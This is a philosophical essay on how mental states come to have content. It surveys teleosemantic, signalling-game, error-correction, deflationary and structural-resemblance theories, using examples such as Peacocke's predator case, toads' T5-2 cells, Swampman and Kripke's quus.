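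Christopher Peacocke objects that a false belief can be more useful than a true one. He imagines a creature that takes predators 30 feet away to be only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and survives more often. On Millikan's theory, if fleeing at that speed is best when a predator is 30 feet away, the creature's state means 30 feet, and the creature has made no mistake. Shea accepts this result for simple systems. He points out that Peacocke's creature also uses the state to aim stones at a distance of 20 feet, and that this second use could give the state a different content. This reply seems right, because if the creature used the state only for running away, it would be hard to say why the state meant 20 feet.

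### A signal that starts with no meaning

Tail slaps and dances have long histories, so it is hard to see from them how a signal first gets its meaning. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis introduced a simple model of this, the signalling game, and Brian Skyrms later studied what happens when players with very little intelligence learn to play it. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the smallest version, which has two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts.

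Suppose the states are rain and dry weather. A sender sees the weather and raises a red or a blue flag, neither of which means anything at the start. A receiver indoors sees only the flag, and either takes an umbrella or leaves it. Both get a reward if the receiver takes the umbrella in rain or leaves it in dry weather.

Each player chooses by drawing balls from urns. The sender has a "rain" urn and a "dry" urn, each containing one red ball and one blue ball. The receiver has a "red" urn and a "blue" urn, each containing one "take" ball and one "leave" ball. The sender draws from the urn for the day's weather and raises a flag of that colour. The receiver draws from the urn for that flag and does what the ball says. They put the balls back, and if they were successful, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. At first every draw is even, so the chance of success is 1/2.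 Here is how four rounds might go:

| Round | Weather | Flag | Umbrella | Reward | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | Red | Take | Yes | 51% |
| 2 | Dry | Blue | Leave | Yes | 56% |
| 3 | Rain | Blue | Leave | No | 56% |
| 4 | Rain | Red | Take | Yes | 59% |

After the second round, the rain urn has two red balls and one blue, and the red urn has two "take" balls and one "leave". On a rainy day, the probability of succeeding with the red flag is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the probability of succeeding with the blue flag is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total chance of success is 5/9, or 56%, and it is the same on a dry day. The players fail in the third round, and they add balls only when they succeed, so nothing changes.

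As rewards accumulate, the flags begin to carry information about the weather. If the favoured ball outnumbers the other by *k* to 1 in every urn, the chance of success is (*k*² + 1)/(*k* + 1)², and the probability of rain given a red flag is *k*/(*k* + 1). The information in a flag is the average of the logarithms for the two kinds of weather, calculated as for the neuron and weighted by how likely each kind of weather is given the flag.

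| Favoured balls to others | Chance of success | Information in each flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 to 1 | 56% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 to 1 | 83% | 0.56 bits |
| 100 to 1 | 98% | 0.92 bits |
| Limit | 100% | 1 bit |

One bit is exactly enough to identify which of two equally likely states holds. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) cites a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that players who learn by reinforcement eventually reach a perfect system, with one signal for each state.

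The proof does not establish which signal will go with which state. Before the first round, the two systems are equally likely, and nothing about red cloth suits it to rain. Red comes to mean rain because of which guesses happened to succeed first and how the players built on those successes. If their first success had come with a blue flag in the rain, blue would have had the early advantage.

The game also shows how a flag can be false. Late in the game, the sender may still draw one of the few blue balls from the rain urn and raise a blue flag, so the receiver leaves the umbrella and gets wet. Every reward for leaving the umbrella at the sight of a blue flag came on a dry day. If the content of a signal is the condition under which responding to it was rewarded, the blue flag meant dry weather, and on this occasion it was false. Correlations alone would show only that blue flags usually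 go with dry weather.

Success is less certain with more states. Hu and colleagues proved that the players' expected success still rises on average, but the players may never reach a perfect system. With three equally likely states and three signals, for example, they may end up using two signals for the first state and one signal for both of the others. They always succeed in the first state and succeed half the time in the others, for an overall rate of 2/3. A perfect signal would carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but the shared signal carries only about 0.58. Hu and colleagues showed that learning has a positive probability of settling into any arrangement of this kind.

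Unequal odds cause a different problem, because a signal can add little when one state is much more likely. If it rains on 90% of days, a receiver who always takes the umbrella succeeds 90% of the time without looking at the flags. In a perfect system, a red flag would carry only 0.15 bits, because rain was likely anyway, and a blue flag would carry 3.3. The average would be 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit under equal odds. The proofs by Hu and colleagues assume equal odds, so they don't guarantee that the flags would come to mean anything here.

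The model leaves out where the rewards come from. Whoever sets up the game decides what counts as success, but in nature something else has to determine it.

### A task and a useful correlation

Shea's own theory combines correlation with a history of success. It covers what he calls subpersonal representations, such as those that guide a reaching arm, not conscious thoughts. On this theory, a state gets its content by carrying information that helps explain how a system performs its task.

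A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has a suitable history. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Its history is suitable if natural selection favoured it, the system learned it from feedback, or it helped the individual organism stay alive. Deliberate design can take the place of this history, but then the content depends on the designer's mind. A mountain chickadee's retrieval of hidden food is robust and has all three kinds of history. When a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain, pressing the lever is also a task function, although learning is the only one of the three in its history.

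Shea limits the history to these three processes because looser definitions count too many effects as functions. If gas leaking from a hose poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it, the leak continues because of its own effects, but few people would say that poisoning repairers is the hose's function.

He explains the rest of the theory with a toy vehicle that moves along a line. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the vehicle's position. Another, *t*, takes random values until the vehicle happens to reach a power source and recharges, which fixes *t*. The vehicle computes the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, uses it to set the speed and direction of its wheels, and stops when δ reaches zero. Once *t* is fixed, the vehicle will return to the power source from anywhere on the line, even if someone pushes it off course. Reaching the power source has become its task function, because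 it does so robustly and learned to do so by recharging there.

Suppose the power source is at 80 centimetres and the vehicle is at 50. Then *t* is 80, *r* is 50 and δ is 30, so the vehicle moves forward. If a fault makes *r* 10 too high, the vehicle stops when *r* reaches 80, but it is only at 70. It fails to recharge because *r* misrepresents its position.

These quantities also carry information about other things. If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, *r* varies with the brightness of the light. But brightness helps explain how the vehicle finds the power source only because brightness varies with position. Shea counts information as content only if it contributes to the explanation directly, without relying on a further correlation like this. So *r* represents position, and δ represents the distance to the power source. The rule doesn't settle, for example, whether *t* represents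 a power source or just a place worth reaching, and Shea accepts that such a simple device has no more definite content than that.

Shea's account, unlike Millikan's, does not require identifying a consumer, the part of the system that uses a signal. This makes it easier to apply to brains, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between areas, and it is often unclear which part is producing a signal and which is using it. Shea also allows content to be based on structural correspondence instead of correlation.

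### Learning from a mistake

Buckner thinks that the content of some representations depends on how an animal would later correct its errors. His account applies to animals that constantly predict what they will perceive and adjust their representations when the predictions fail. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" Buckner says that her concept was already about cats, because she was likely to learn to exclude tigers once she noticed the differences. Her past use of the concept might suggest that it covered both animals, since she had never been able to tell them apart, but then she would not have been wrong to call the tiger a kitty.

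The content of a representation in a given environment is the property it would most probably become better at indicating if error-correcting learning changed it. An animal that keeps making the same mistake whatever the evidence has no content of this kind, though it may have simpler contents from evolution or conditioning.

Buckner argues that this is not circular, because the girl can notice her mistake without already knowing what her concept is about. She only needs to notice that a prediction has failed. If she expects a cat to be small and to miaow, a huge roaring animal will surprise her, and she can adjust the concept without knowing where the adjustments will lead. Nor does the future have to affect the present, because each correction depends on what she expects and perceives at the time.

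Buckner applies the theory to a dispute about whether animals understand what others can see, or respond only to visible cues such as the direction of a rival's gaze. In an experiment with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens first learned to look through a peephole to see where a person was hiding food. Later they hid their own food while the peephole was open and recorded sounds of another raven came from the next room. They behaved much as they did when a rival was in full view, although there was no gaze to follow and they had never hidden food near an open peephole before. Buckner takes this to show that their representation was about seeing all along, and had gained a new cue. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, but the theory usefully suggests a test, which is to give an animal evidence that it is wrong, or a new source of evidence, and see what changes.

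Shea had already raised two objections to explaining function by future benefits. Too many effects might be beneficial in some circumstances, and a benefit that has not yet occurred can't explain why an animal acts as it does now. Buckner's theory largely avoids the first problem by considering only the most likely corrections in a particular environment. It also has an answer to the second, since the girl's readiness to learn is a fact about her now. But it makes the content of her concept depend on probabilities that may be hard to establish. Buckner accepts that a child's concept might be midway between cats and tigers and later split in two.

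### Twin Earth and Swampman

All these theories imply that a person could examine every detail of a brain and still not know what its states are about. Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion about words with a different argument. In 1975, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could analyse either liquid, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water". Putnam argued that the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, although nothing in their heads explains the difference (ignoring the water in their bodies).

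A historical theory of content can explain this because the Earth man learned to use his concept by drinking and washing in H₂O, and his double learned by drinking and washing in XYZ. This explanation assumes that the history makes each concept refer to a particular compound rather than to drinkable liquid in general, which both men have also dealt with. But the general point doesn't depend on chemistry. If Shea's vehicle had exactly the same internal settings but sat on a bench with no power source, *t* would not represent a power source's location.

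Swampman is a harder case because it has no past. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. Davidson held that it would not recognize the friends, since it had never met them, and that it would have no thoughts. Theories that base content on selection or learning seem to imply the same, at least for its first moments.

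Many people find it unbelievable that Davidson had beliefs and Swampman has none, when no examination of their bodies could tell them apart. If Swampman opens the fridge and takes out a sandwich, the natural explanation is that he wanted food and thought there was some in the fridge. The same explanation was true of Davidson the day before, and it predicts Swampman's behaviour just as well.

Millikan replies that the predictions succeed only by accident. Humans form a real kind because they share a line of descent, and Swampman is outside it, so there is no reason to expect him to be like humans in other ways. Shea thinks this reply is incomplete, because Swampman would also fall off a cliff as a human would, and nobody would call that an accident. Falling depends on present mass, not ancestry. Millikan needs to show that thinking is more like belonging to a species than like having a mass.

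Papineau replies that his theory is about what content has turned out to be in the actual world. There are no swamp creatures, so it doesn't matter if the theory conflicts with our intuitions about them. If there were many of them, we might explain behaviour differently. Shea objects that Papineau concedes too much by allowing that present properties would explain behaviour equally well. If they did, the absence of swamp creatures would be no reason to prefer the historical account.

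Shea argues that history explains something that present properties can't. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reliably reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Both are equally consistent, so if reliably producing a result were enough for success, both would be succeeding. Shea concludes that neither is right or wrong yet, and there is no success or failure for content to explain. After a while, the first monkey's reaching will have fed it and the second's will not. Only then does the first have a task at which it can fail. A creature created by lightning would therefore begin to acquire contents almost at once, whereas a theory that relied on evolution alone would have to deny it contents even after a long life.

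An obvious response is that the first monkey is better off from the start, because it is about to eat. Shea would answer with his objections to future benefits. These are reasonable objections to a general theory of function, but it is still hard to believe that the first grape the monkey grasps is not a success.

Shea also limits his claim. He allows that a swamp human might have conscious thoughts with content from the first moment, because the content of such thoughts may not depend on history. This makes his theory easier to accept, but it leaves unexplained what content Swampman's thoughts about the sandwich would have, and why.

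Buckner's theory seems more likely to allow Swampman thoughts with content, because it bases content on how he would correct his mistakes, and he would correct them just as Davidson would have. But Buckner also requires the error-correcting system to be functioning properly. If proper functioning depends on past selection, Swampman's thoughts still have no content. If it doesn't, he can think about cats as soon as he steps out of the swamp, provided there are cats in his world. The same brain in a place where the only such animals were ocelots might have a concept of ocelots instead.

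## Whether physical facts settle what a state means

People who agree that a state gets its content from its history may still disagree about what that content is. Philosophers have argued for decades over the example of a frog, which snaps at flies but also at pellets and other small, dark things that move past it. They disagree about whether, when the frog snaps at a pellet, its brain has mistaken the pellet for food or correctly registered something small, dark and moving.

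### Toads and cardboard

Toads raise the same problem, and neuroscientists have studied their hunting closely. Neander explains in *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* that a toad normally goes after something of a suitable size that moves in the direction of its length, as a worm does. Crickets, millipedes and even small mice can fit this description, but a worm that an experimenter strings up and moves sideways does not. The state that carries the content seems to be rapid firing in the T5-2 cells of the optic tectum, a part of the brain. A strip of cardboard moved lengthwise also makes these cells fire, and so can a stunned cricket moved sideways if the toad has brain damage.

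Whether the cells have made a mistake depends on what their firing means:

| What makes the cells fire | If the content is "food" | If the content is "worm-like" |
|---|---|---|
| A worm crawling past | Correct | Correct |
| Cardboard moved lengthwise | False | Correct |
| A stunned cricket moved sideways | Correct | False |

A third candidate is "prey". This would differ from "food" if, for example, someone had poisoned the worm.

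Millikan's theory favours the reading "food", because snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when it got them something nourishing. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. He counts a call as true when the response it produces suits the circumstances.

Neander favors "worm-like" as the content of the toad's visual state (or, for the frog, something like "small, dark and moving"). She argues that a visual system works from the light that reaches the eyes, so it must represent a thing's visible features before invisible ones, such as whether it is nourishing. If worm-like things are edible often enough, a toad that recognizes only their shape and movement will still get fed. The toad doesn't need the concept of prey that an ecologist needs to describe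 the worm as its prey.

Experiments can rule out some answers. An influential study from 1959 placed the frog's recognition of its target in the retina, but later work found that several structures in the midbrain are involved. If future experiments found other cells that fire only at shapes the toad has learned are edible, "food" would better describe what those cells represent. On Buckner's theory, it would also matter whether a toad that kept catching cardboard would learn to ignore it.

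Millikan and Neander could agree about every recording from the toad's T5-2 cells, so recordings can't settle their disagreement. They could also agree that these cells fired at worm-like things in the toad's ancestors, and that this was useful because those things were usually food. They disagree about which part of this history determines content. For Millikan it is the part that explains why snapping was useful, and for Neander it is the part that explains how the toad picks out its target.

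Some contents can be combined. The T5-2 cells also register roughly where the target is and send signals that make the toad turn towards it, so their firing could mean both "something worm-like is over there" and "turn that way". Neander points out that these don't compete, since the toad could be right about what the target is and wrong about where it is. "Food" and "worm-like" do compete, because firing at the cardboard is a mistake only if the content is "food".

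Perhaps the toad's state has no more definite content than this, as Shea accepts for his toy vehicle. Neander allows that there may be some indeterminacy in simple processing of this kind, but she thinks her own thoughts about rabbits are about rabbits and not, say, about rabbit parts that are still attached. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that no amount of observation would tell a linguist which of these a speaker of an unknown language meant by "gavagai", a word the speaker used when rabbits were around. Saul Kripke later raised a similar doubt about what people mean by their own words.

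### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined a function called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

So 2 quus 2 is 4 and 55 quus 55 is 110, just as with addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Suppose Ann has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, so to keep using the word in the same way, she should say 5.

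All of Ann's past answers fit both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic isn't questioning her memory. He lets her use any fact about her past behaviour or her mind, and asks which of them made it true that she meant plus. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest she meant the other function, but if the suggestion is false, some fact should make it false.

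Ann might say that she learned a rule for adding, by which she puts two heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic will ask how she knows that "count" didn't mean "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it. Any further rule she gives will raise the same question. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of someone who says "I love Sarah" for the first time, where the sceptic asks whether this fits what the speaker used to mean by "love".

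A more promising answer is that Ann meant plus because she was disposed to give sums. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. This rules out the original quus, but the sceptic can define another version that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers Ann could add and gives 5 for larger ones. As Boghossian explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), if she means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to use the sign. Her dispositions, however, are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to read in her lifetime.

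Looking inside a calculator can rule out some functions, but it doesn't settle which one the calculator computes. An engineer could see that an ordinary calculator doesn't compute the original quus, because it has no way to check whether a number is at least 57. But if the calculator has room for only eight digits, its circuits fit both addition and a function that gives 5 for all larger numbers. Saying that it would go on adding if it had more digits and never broke down doesn't help, because there are many ways to enlarge a calculator, and to say which of them preserve its function, we need to know already that its function is addition.

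Dispositions also seem unable to explain what makes an answer correct. Suppose Ben regularly forgets to carry. He adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, then adds 6 and 5 and answers 115. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, 115 is the right answer for that function, and he has made no mistake. (Joan's belief about the fox had the same problem when its content was whatever caused it.) Considering only the answers he would give if he made no mistakes assumes we already know which answers are mistakes.

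Another reply is that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what Ann meant, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for those hypotheses to be about. David Lewis's work suggests a response. He proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a property's naturalness is part of what makes it the meaning of a word. On that view, simplicity or naturalness is part of what makes it true that Ann meant plus. This would exclude quus, but it requires an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

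Millikan answered Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly chases passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how the target's image moves across his eye. His ancestors did not meet every possible angle, so their turns also fit a rule with an exception for some angle that never came up. Millikan replies that the simple rule fully explains why those males caught females and left offspring, and that adding an exception that never applied doesn't improve the explanation. A fly that turns the wrong way has broken the rule, even if damage has left him disposed to turn that way every time.

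This answers the problem about mistakes well, because it bases the standard on what helped in the past instead of on what the fly does now. It still relies on simplicity to exclude the strange rules, though here simplicity is part of what makes something a good explanation of the flies' success. The answer is less complete for arithmetic. Natural selection did not favour people for adding 68 and 57, so the standard would have to come from learning, and Ann's teachers corrected her only on small numbers. Millikan would need to show that the simple rule also best explains why Ann's lessons succeeded.

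Some philosophers would still object that selection can't supply the right kind of standard. They think that if Ann means plus, she has a reason to say 125 and ought to say it, whereas a heart has no reason to pump. Others deny that meaning something creates any such reason or obligation. They accept only that 125 is the correct answer, which is much easier for a physical theory to explain.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no such thing as meaning anything by a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke found this intolerable and credited Wittgenstein with a "sceptical solution". Roughly, the solution is that no fact about Ann makes it true that she means plus, but we may properly say she does if her answers usually agree with ours.

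### The hard problem of content

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called the origin of meaning probably the second hardest puzzle in the philosophy of mind, after consciousness. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin gave one version of it the name "the hard problem of content" in a 2013 book. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, reconstructs their argument, which goes roughly like this:

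1. Covariation is not content. The number of rings in a tree covaries with the tree's age, but the rings don't say anything true or false about it.
2. A naturalistic explanation of content may not appeal to anything magical. (Hutto and Myin borrow this rule from Michael Wheeler, who calls it the Muggle constraint.)
3. The only kind of information that meets this condition is covariation.
4. So a naturalistic theory can't explain content by appealing to information alone.
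5. Adding natural selection doesn't help, because selection favours responses that work, whether or not they involve anything true.
6. So we must either give up explaining content naturalistically or give up the idea that basic minds have content.
7. Naturalistic explanation is worth keeping, and we can explain what basic minds do without content, so we should conclude that they have none.

Hutto and Myin use "basic minds" to mean roughly the kinds of cognition that don't depend on language. One of their examples is a female cricket looking for a mate. According to Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, the male's song has a rhythm and tone that suit the female's auditory system, and she finds him by continually responding to the song as she moves. This explanation doesn't require her to have an internal description of where he is.

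Hutto and Myin think an animal such as the cricket can be directed at something because evolution shaped its responses to that thing, without representing it in a way that could be true or false. On their view, the frog is directed at something when it snaps, and there is no further question about whether it represents food or a small, dark, moving thing. Hutto and Satne (2015) similarly say in *The natural origins of content* that progress requires giving up the assumption that all directedness involves content.

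Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accepts the first step but says that naturalistic theories never relied on covariation alone. Covariation is symmetrical, so if a tree's rings covary with its age, its age also covaries with its rings. But a map can represent a city without the city representing the map. In addition, a relation holds only if both related things exist, so if content were just a relation to what a state is about, nobody could represent something that doesn't exist.

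Miłkowski thinks Dretske's appeal to functions solves the hard problem in principle, even if Dretske's theory has other faults. When a person with a visual impairment hallucinates strange figures, for example, activity in the visual system fails to perform its function of indicating what is in view, so its content is false.

Miłkowski also draws on Donald MacKay, an early researcher in cybernetics, who explained the meaning of a message by how it changes what the receiver is ready to do. A small lamp that turns off when a stereo does has only two states, but the change can affect many of the owner's later choices. A modern display has far more possible states but may make little difference to someone who can't read. As in Millikan's theory, what a signal means depends partly on its receiver.

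Miłkowski is right that covariation was never the whole theory, but Hutto and Myin also have an argument about functions. In a summary of their later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, they accept that selection gives an animal's responses a standard, but deny that this standard makes a state true or false. A heart that fails to pump has malfunctioned, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. So the real disagreement is about step 5. If a part's function is to indicate something, it is natural to think that the part can be wrong about it. But the disagreement about the toad shows how hard it is to establish what that function is, so the claim that theorists solved the problem long ago seems too strong.

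Miłkowski's other charge is that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard to language. They accept that sentences can be true or false, but nobody has a complete naturalistic account of truth for English either. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for certain formal languages but said the definition did not work for natural ones. We can say what would make simple English sentences true, but according to Miłkowski we can do the same for simple mental representations. The lack of a complete theory should therefore count against content in both cases or in neither. Someone who rejected content in both cases would have to say that nothing is ever true, and so could not claim that this view is true.

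Hutto and Myin reply that a problem can be impossible for a theory with few resources to solve but solvable for one with more. They think content began with social practices in which language users hold themselves to standards beyond their own responses. They would use anthropology and developmental psychology to explain those practices. This explanation would be circular if people needed contentful thoughts to join the practices. Hutto and Myin say people don't need such thoughts, because basic minds can be directed at things and other people without content.

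This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't yet explain how anything comes to be true or false. If a group of animals whose states have no content starts correcting one another's noises, we still need to know what makes a noise false and not just unwelcome. Kripke's problem also returns, because a community has corrected only a limited number of sums, and its corrections fit plus and some version of quus equally well.

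Neumann argues from experiments that content does not depend on language. In one, infants of 6 and 12 months normally showed no sign of remembering a picture a day after seeing it, but they did remember it if they had seen it just after watching someone play with a puppet. Neumann infers that they had stored both experiences *as* something, which would require content. The experiment is useful evidence about how infants' memories are connected, but Hutto and Myin could reply that one experience strengthened the memory of the other without either being true or false. To settle the matter, experimenters would have to find behaviour that only a state with content could explain.

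### Egan's useful gloss

Frances Egan thinks neuroscientists can go on talking about content without waiting for a theory of it. In a summary of her 2025 book, Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, distinguishes a scientific theory from the "gloss" that scientists put on it. The theory of how we see edges would describe:

- the mathematical function that the cells compute;
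- the steps and structures they use to compute it;
- the reliable correlations between those structures and things in the animal's normal environment.

In the vision scientist David Marr's theory, for example, early visual processing smooths out small variations in the light and calculates how quickly brightness changes across the image. Sharp changes often occur at edges, so this calculation helps an animal find its way around. Egan thinks this explains the animal's success without saying that its cells represent edges. In her view, saying that they represent edges is a gloss that connects the theory to our original question of how animals see edges, and lets us count some responses as accurate and others as mistakes.

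Egan's view makes the frog case much less puzzling. We can say its brain state means "fly" if we want to explain its place in the local ecology, "food" if we want to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" if we want to explain how the mechanism works. There is no further fact about which of these is the real content. She has also argued that Shea relies on practical considerations without recognizing it, and that the contents in his theory don't explain anything.

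Neander objected to an earlier version of this view. If content depends on what scientists aim to explain, it depends on aims that have content too, since aiming to explain vision is different from aiming to explain recessions. Philosophers call content "derived" when it comes from other content, as when a road sign means "stop" because people decided it should. Other content is "original". Egan seems to treat the frog's content as derived from the scientists' aims, but then we need to know where those aims get their content.

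Neander also asked why it would be useful to attribute content if there is no such thing. If scientists will eventually stop attributing content, Egan's view is a delayed form of eliminativism, the view that content doesn't exist and science should drop it. If they will always need to attribute it, that looks like evidence that content is real. Even if "food" suits one good explanation and "worm-like" suits another, the state may really have each content relative to the explanation it suits.

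Egan replied in a comment that she was only describing how cognitive scientists attribute content, not offering a theory of what representation really is. This answers the objection about aims as long as the account excludes scientists' own thoughts. But in the book she extends it to ordinary beliefs. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, explains Egan's comparison with temperature. To say that an object is at 20°C is to locate its temperature on a scale, not to say that it is related to the number 20. Similarly, to say that someone believes it is raining is to use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in them. But if attributing aims is also a gloss, it seems to depend on the attributor's aims, which raises Neander's question again.

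Orlandi objects that a toad's cells may represent something even if we are unsure exactly what. Some descriptions of what they represent are better than others, and how the mechanism works limits the choice. This is a fair criticism of any quick argument that a state has no content because its content is indeterminate. It leaves open whether facts about the mechanism narrow the choice enough.

There is also a dispute about whether scientists could leave content out. Mace and Roskies point out in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists usually find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they think it represents. As they learn more, they may also revise their view of the vehicle, for example by deciding that the timing of a cell's pulses matters as well as their rate. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that her theory already includes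 those correlations, and that an idea can help scientists discover a structure without being part of the finished theory. Her answer seems right about the finished theory, although it makes her distinction less useful as a description of scientists' daily work.

### Faces, shape and appearance

Heemskerk argues in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) that content is sometimes part of the theory itself. Heemskerk accepts two of Egan's conditions for this. First, scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change how the system works. Second, the content must depend on facts about the system, not on what is convenient to say.

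His example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in macaque monkeys that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. They found that each cell responds as if it multiplies the numbers by its own set of weights and adds up the results, a calculation called a dot product. Cells in one brain area respond mainly to shape, and those in another mainly to appearance.

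Suppose, to simplify, that a face is described by two numbers, 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A shape cell with weights of 2 and 0 gives (2 × 3) + (0 × 1) = 6. An appearance cell with weights of 0 and 2 gives (0 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 2. Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that the mathematical function can't distinguish them. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they represent.

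Egan could reply that the weights are part of the function, so the two cells compute different functions. Heemskerk considers this reply and says that nothing in the mathematics explains why a cell has the weights it has. The weights model how the cell responds to features of real faces. But Egan's theory already includes correlations with the environment, so she could accept this explanation of the weights and still deny that it involves content.

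Heemskerk answers that a cell correlates with too many things. The cells that respond to faces also correlate with hands, since faces and hands usually occur together, but hands don't help a monkey recognize a face. He would narrow the list to what the system can detect and what later parts of the brain can decode, or recover from the cells' activity. In an example he borrows from Neander, something is "grue" if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after that. A green detector will also have detected grue in every case so far, but a real grue detector would need a clock, so a brain area with no access to a clock doesn't represent grue. Heemskerk suggests that a toad, too, may be able to decode only small black dots, even if it feeds on flies, which supports Neander's side of that dispute.

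It matters whether the brain itself does the decoding. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at from the activity of about 200 cells, but that shows only what researchers with a computer can recover. They hypothesize that the brain decodes faces in the same way, and Heemskerk accepts that this needs further testing. He also agrees with Egan that saying these cells represent "faces" is just a gloss, because the study defines shape precisely but uses "face" in its ordinary sense.

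This is a better answer to Egan than pointing out that neuroscientists often talk about representation, because it gives a reason to prefer some contents to others and experiments can test it. But it explains which features a cell carries information about better than it explains what makes the cell's activity false. If a shape cell fires strongly in response to a narrow face because of random noise, Egan can describe this as a departure from the cell's usual response, and call it an error only in the gloss.

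### What each side still has to show

Heemskerk would need to explain why that noisy response is an error even when nobody is studying the monkey. He might appeal to selected functions, but then he would face the question that divides Millikan and Neander. They need a reason, independent of our interests, for letting one part of the toad's history determine content. They also need to explain how learning could give Ann a standard for sums nobody has done.

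Hutto and Myin have the opposite task. They need to explain how creatures whose mental states have no content could develop a practice in which some noises are true and others false, and why evolution couldn't have given a toad's brain states a simpler standard of correctness. Egan needs to explain what gives the scientists' aims their content, if it isn't another person's gloss.

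## When the structure of activity mirrors what it represents

In the signalling game, red came to mean rain by luck, and blue would have worked just as well. A map, by contrast, suits its city because its dots are arranged like the places they stand for. If the station is closer to the museum than to the harbour, the station's dot is closer to the museum's dot than to the harbour's. Perhaps some brain states also suit their contents because of how the states themselves are organized.

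Philosophers call this structural representation, in which relations among vehicles match relations among the things represented. Shea defines the match as follows. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things. There is a structural correspondence if some function *f* assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles,

V(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if H(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

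On a map where 1 centimetre stands for 10 kilometres, V might be the relation "less than 5 centimetres apart" between dots, and H the relation "less than 50 kilometres apart" between cities. If the dots for Cardiff and Swansea are 6.5 centimetres apart, V does not hold between the dots and H does not hold between the cities.

The relations within a representation can differ in kind from the relations they mirror, as when differences in height on a graph stand for differences in price. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this second-order resemblance. First-order resemblance consists of shared properties, as when a red patch stands for a red apple. Only the second-order kind is a plausible basis for mental content in general, since nothing in the brain turns red and round when someone sees an apple.

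A map is well suited to representing distances because the layout of its dots mirrors the layout of the towns. A reader can measure 190 distances on a map of 20 towns using only 20 dots, and one more dot adds another 20 distances. A list would need a separate entry for each distance.

A structure can mirror what it represents without getting its content from that match. Shea imagines a list of names for which someone has stipulated that larger type means a taller person. The type sizes match the heights, but they stand for heights only because of the stipulation.

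### What a resemblance can cause

O'Brien thinks resemblance does help to give mental states their content, because otherwise it would be hard to see how content could affect what anyone does. He starts with three widely accepted claims:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content.
2. The brain's internal properties do not determine that content.
3. The brain causes behaviour because of its internal properties.

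If a thought is about water because of what caused such thoughts in the past, that history seems to add nothing to the present activity that moves the thinker's hand towards the glass. Arbitrary labels have a similar problem. A suitcase tagged 7 goes to London because someone set the sorting machine to send sevens there, not because of anything about the number itself.

O'Brien uses a thermostat's metal strip to illustrate content that does make a difference. The room's temperature causes changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature varies in an orderly way with the temperature. The thermostat would fail if the strip warmed up but kept its shape, even though the causal connection would remain. It would still work if the curvature followed the temperature without being caused by it. O'Brien concludes that the match between curvature and temperature explains how the thermostat controls the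 furnace.

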